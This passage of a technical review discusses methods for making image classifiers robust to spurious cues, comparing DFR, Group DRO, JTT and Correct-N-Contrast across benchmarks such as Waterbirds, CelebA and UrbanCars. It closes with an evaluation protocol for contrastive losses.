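| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the bottom row was given no images of waterbirds on land during this training, yet it recognised birds almost as well as the others when the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's output for an image is close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. When the two contributions are nearly separate, a new last layer can reduce the background's contribution while keeping the bird's.

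These networks started from ImageNet weights, so their bird features may have come from pretraining. A second experiment used networks trained from random weights. The top half of each image contained a handwritten 0 or 1 as the cue, and the bottom half contained the object to classify: a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. When the cue and class were perfectly correlated, worst-group accuracy was 0%. But a linear classifier trained on balanced data could still predict the class from the representation for the digits and clothes, though it did much worse for the cars and trucks. When the cue conflicted with the class in 1% of the images, the linear classifier could predict the class in all three cases.

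Last-layer retraining failed mainly when the core feature was hard to learn and no training image conflicted with the cue. Choosing contrastive pairs doesn't solve this problem, because the required pairs don't exist without conflicting images.

DFR's benchmark results are also partly due to its extra data. If the Waterbirds validation set has the same class proportions as the training set, it contains about 140 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports results for a version of DFR that retrains the last layer on balanced training data instead of validation data. This version reached 90.2% on Waterbirds but only 80.7% on CelebA, eight points below Correct-N-Contrast. A likely reason is that the network has already fitted the training images, so their representations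 are a poor guide to those of new images.

*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applied DFR to medical data and concluded that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues themselves found that retraining the last layer reduced an ImageNet network's reliance on texture much less than training the whole network did. When the shape and texture of an image disagreed, the original network's predictions matched the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on them gave 81.4%.

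They also cite a follow-up study by Izmailov and colleagues, in which ERM features were about as good as those learned with specialised methods such as Group DRO. An equivalent test for contrastive learning would take an ERM encoder and a contrastively trained one, and retrain the last layer of each on the same balanced data. If the two scored alike, contrastive training would have added nothing beyond what retraining the last layer of the ERM model achieves.

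### A benchmark of more than 5,000 models

Joshi and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models to compare eight methods with ERM on five image datasets. None of the eight is contrastive, probably because of a problem reported in an earlier paper. In *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced SpuCo, a software package that implements the main methods, including Correct-N-Contrast. They found "a substantial disparity" in Correct-N-Contrast's numbers and couldn't resolve it after contacting its authors. They left the method out of their tables, so the size and direction of the disparity are unknown.

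Two of the five datasets are new. SpuCoAnimals has two classes of birds and two of dogs, with the background as the cue. SpuCoSun reverses the usual roles, since the classes are four kinds of scene and the cue is an object in the scene. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Group labels used for training | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | SpuCoAnimals | SpuCoSun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
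| ERM | None | 80.1% | 78.7% | 56.8% | 39.0% | 29.3% |
| JTT | None | 83.1% | 81.5% | 68.3% | 57.4% | 55.8% |
| EIIL | None | 83.5% | 78.9% | 78.9% | 64.9% | 65.9% |
| SPARE | None | 91.6% | 86.5% | 80.5% | 61.6% | 62.2% |
| SSA | Validation set | 85.1% | 89.4% | 78.7% | 64.4% | 68.7% |
| DFR | Validation set | 90.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 66.5% | 67.3% |
| Group DRO | Training set | 85.7% | 89.4% | 78.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% |
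| Group balancing | Training set | 88.1% | 88.6% | 82.7% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| PDE | Training set | 90.3% | 91.0% | 84.3% | 70.1% | 67.6% |

EIIL and SPARE infer groups from an ERM network. EIIL then applies Group DRO, and SPARE balances the inferred groups. SSA learns to predict group labels from the validation set. PDE starts training on a small balanced set and gradually adds the rest of the training data. Every method, including ERM, was tuned using validation group labels.

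Group balancing beat the more elaborate Group DRO on every dataset except CelebA. JTT, the method most similar to Correct-N-Contrast in how it finds conflicts, was the weakest of the eight methods on every dataset except CelebA, where EIIL did worse.

The gap between average and worst-group accuracy grew with the number of groups. Averaged over the eight methods, it was about 5 points on the datasets with four groups, 13 with eight and 15 with sixteen. Part of this growth is statistical, because the lowest of many noisy measurements tends to be too low. If all 16 groups in SpuCoSun, each with about 250 test images, had a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest measured accuracy would still average about 75.5%.

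Methods with better worst-group accuracy tended to have clearly lower average accuracy on SpuCoAnimals, but not on UrbanCars. Both datasets have eight groups, but SpuCoAnimals has four classes instead of two. This suggests that having more classes makes it harder to keep average accuracy high, though the datasets differ in other ways too, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge.

The two versions of SpuCoSun allow a more controlled test of cues that networks learn late. In the fast version, the object that goes with recreational scenes is always a golf ball. In the slow version, it can be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, which takes longer to learn. From the fast to the slow version, worst-group accuracy fell from 63.5% to 55.8% for JTT and from 66.3% to 62.2% for SPARE, but rose from 64.4% to 69.9% for group balancing.

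When a network learns the cue slowly, its early predictions partly reflect the core features, so the cue is harder to identify from them. Correct-N-Contrast also estimates the cue from an ERM network, so it would probably have the same difficulty.

### When suppressing one cue strengthens another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset for testing two spurious cues at once. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The two cues are the background and an object next to the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each cue matches the class in 95% of the training images, independently of the other.

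The table shows how far accuracy falls below the average when the background ("BG"), the object beside the car ("object"), or both conflict with the class.

| Method | Cue labels used in training | Average accuracy | Drop, BG conflicts | Drop, object conflicts | Drop, both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | BG | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
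| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| DFR | Both | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |
| JTT, first network trained for 1 epoch | None | 95.9% | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, first network trained for 2 epochs | None | 94.6% | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |

When Group DRO had labels for only one cue, it used that cue less, but the drop for the other cue more than doubled. JTT's result depended on when its first network stopped training. After one epoch, the predictions of an ERM network matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. JTT therefore corrected mainly for the background in one case and for the object in the other.

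Li and colleagues did not test any supervised contrastive methods, but Correct-N-Contrast would probably behave like JTT, because its pairs differ in whichever cue the first network relied on. The triplet model with a background and a watermark predicts the same problem.

Their own method did much better, with drops of 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. It creates training images by swapping backgrounds and objects between the classes, and trains a separate last layer for each kind of change. It needs no cue labels for individual images, but someone must know which cues to alter.

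Tuning accounts for part of the problem. Joshi and colleagues tuned the existing methods more carefully on UrbanCars and improved worst-group accuracy by 23 points on average. DFR reached 81.9%, whereas Li and colleagues' figures imply about 44.5% on images where both cues conflict. The data used to retrain the last layer may explain much of this difference. Joshi and colleagues used the validation set, which has about 125 images in each of the eight groups, while the training set has only about 20 images in which both cues conflict.

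### Newer methods

Evidential Alignment is a recent method that uses no group labels at all, even to choose settings. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, freeze an ERM network and train a last layer that outputs an amount of evidence $e_k$ for each of the $K$ classes. Its uncertainty about an image is

$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_k (e_k + 1)}$$

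They then retrain the last layer on half of the validation set. Correctly classified images get a weight of 1, and misclassified ones get a weight of $u$. The paper describes this as giving misclassified images more weight, but $u$ can't exceed 1. With two classes and a total evidence of 8, for example, a misclassified image gets a weight of only 0.2. The implementation may differ from the printed formula.

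Evidential Alignment reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.2% on Waterbirds, 3.7 points above Correct-N-Contrast, and 84.4% on CelebA, 4.4 points below it. Backgrounds are evenly split in the Waterbirds validation set, so retraining on it removes most of the correlation even without labels. Retraining on CelebA's validation set doesn't have this effect, which may be why the method does less well there.

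Methods that discover latent groups first infer the groups and then train with them. GIC (2024), for example, looks for the spurious cue by comparing the training set with a reference dataset. It scored 86.3% on Waterbirds, about two points below Correct-N-Contrast, and 89.4% on CelebA, about half a point above it.

Hierarchical ambiguity sets extend Group DRO to account for small groups whose training examples may be unrepresentative. During training, the method moves each representation slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The maximum distance is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the group's size. On Waterbirds, this makes the maximum about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. The method uses group labels for every training image and scored 90.8% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, about two points above Correct-N-Contrast on each.

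Its advantage was larger when the minority group changed. In one test, none of the blond men in the training set wore glasses, and all of those in the test set did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the normal dataset to 59.8%, while the new method scored 72.1%. The paper didn't test Correct-N-Contrast in this setting. The blond men in its training pairs would also all have been without glasses, so it would have had no direct way to learn that glasses don't matter.

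### How evaluations can mislead

The same method can have quite different scores in different papers. These are published worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

| Source | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | DFR | Correct-N-Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 62.6% | 83.8% | 89.9% | – | 88.5% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.5% |
| Joshi and colleagues | 80.1% | 83.1% | 85.7% | 90.6% | – |
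| Ye and colleagues | 72.6% | 86.7% | – | 92.9% | 88.5% |
| *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* | 62.6% | 83.8% | 90.6% | 90.2% | 88.5% |

Correct-N-Contrast appears four times with the same accuracy and standard deviation, so the later papers evidently copied the original result and the last column contains only one measurement. Group DRO varies even more if we include the 78.6% from the SCER paper.

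How much Correct-N-Contrast improves on ERM depends heavily on which ERM result is used for comparison. It is 26 points better in the first row but only 8 points better in the third. In the earlier SpuCo paper, Joshi and colleagues scored 65.7% with basic ERM, 74.9% after adding image augmentation, and 80.1% after also stopping at the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. That last step uses group labels, so some results reported as "ERM" rely on them.

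Choosing settings matters just as much for the other methods. Averaged over methods, the worst settings within the recommended ranges gave at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy of the best settings. A method described as needing no group labels may therefore work poorly when there are none to tune it with. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has validation data with group labels should also train on it.

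Pretraining can hide how much a method contributes. In the earlier SpuCo paper, DFR, Group DRO and group balancing scored between 85% and 91% on Waterbirds with ImageNet weights, but only about 51% with random weights, which is no better than guessing. On SpuCoAnimals, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 9.5% for a small network trained from random weights and 39.0% for a larger one that started from CLIP weights. That difference is about as large as the gain from the best methods, so comparing results across the two set-ups would reveal little about the methods.

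Small test groups make many published differences uncertain. If blond men are as rare in CelebA's test set as in its training set, the test set contains about 170 of them. At an accuracy of 89%, the 95% margin of error is nearly 5 points, but the scores of Correct-N-Contrast, DFR and Group DRO on CelebA lie within one point of each other. Retraining with different random seeds doesn't remove this uncertainty, because every run uses the same test images.

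Correcting the mislabelled birds in Waterbirds raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1%. This 3.5-point gain is larger than most differences between the leading methods.

Papers may also define the groups differently. Kirichenko and colleagues report 70.1% for DFR on CivilComments, while Ye and colleagues report 81.8%. The gap might exist because one paper merged the 16 groups into fewer, larger ones. If so, the 68.9% for Correct-N-Contrast in Ye and colleagues' table isn't comparable with the figures of about 80% beside it.

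Even a fair ranking on one dataset may not hold on another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++, a dataset of objects in different contexts. They measure how much a spurious correlation contributes to a dataset's difficulty with

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of the worst group} \mid \text{ERM model})}$$

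where the reweighted model gives small groups more weight in training. $K$ is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so reweighting helps the worst group on the first but not on the second. They recommend computing $K$ for a new dataset and choosing the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. On six of eight datasets this beat choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks, though by no more than 2.3 points.

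### A test protocol

Someone who wants to know whether a contrastive loss helps on their own data could proceed as follows:

1. **Label the cue in a validation set and a separate test set.** Give every method the same labels, and record whether it uses them for training or only for choosing settings.
2. **Break the correlation in the test set.** Include every combination of class and cue, with about 400 images of each. At 90% accuracy, this gives a margin of error of about 3 points. If some combinations are too rare to collect, edit the images to change the cue and count how many predictions change.
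3. **Tune ERM as carefully as the contrastive method.** Use the same pretrained weights, augmentation, number of settings tried and rule for choosing among them. Also train with cross-entropy alone on the batches that the contrastive method uses, to separate the effect of the loss from that of balancing.
4. **Report the accuracy of every group as well as the average.** Run each method with several random seeds, and give the margin of error from the number of test images separately.
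5. **Probe both encoders for the cue.** Train a linear probe within each class and test it on new images. Then fit the same balanced last layer to the ERM encoder and the contrastive encoder. If their worst-group accuracies match, retraining the last layer of the ERM network is the cheaper solution.
6. **Measure other plausible cues separately.** Compare the drop for each cue with ERM's, since a smaller drop for the background can come with a larger one for something else in the picture.
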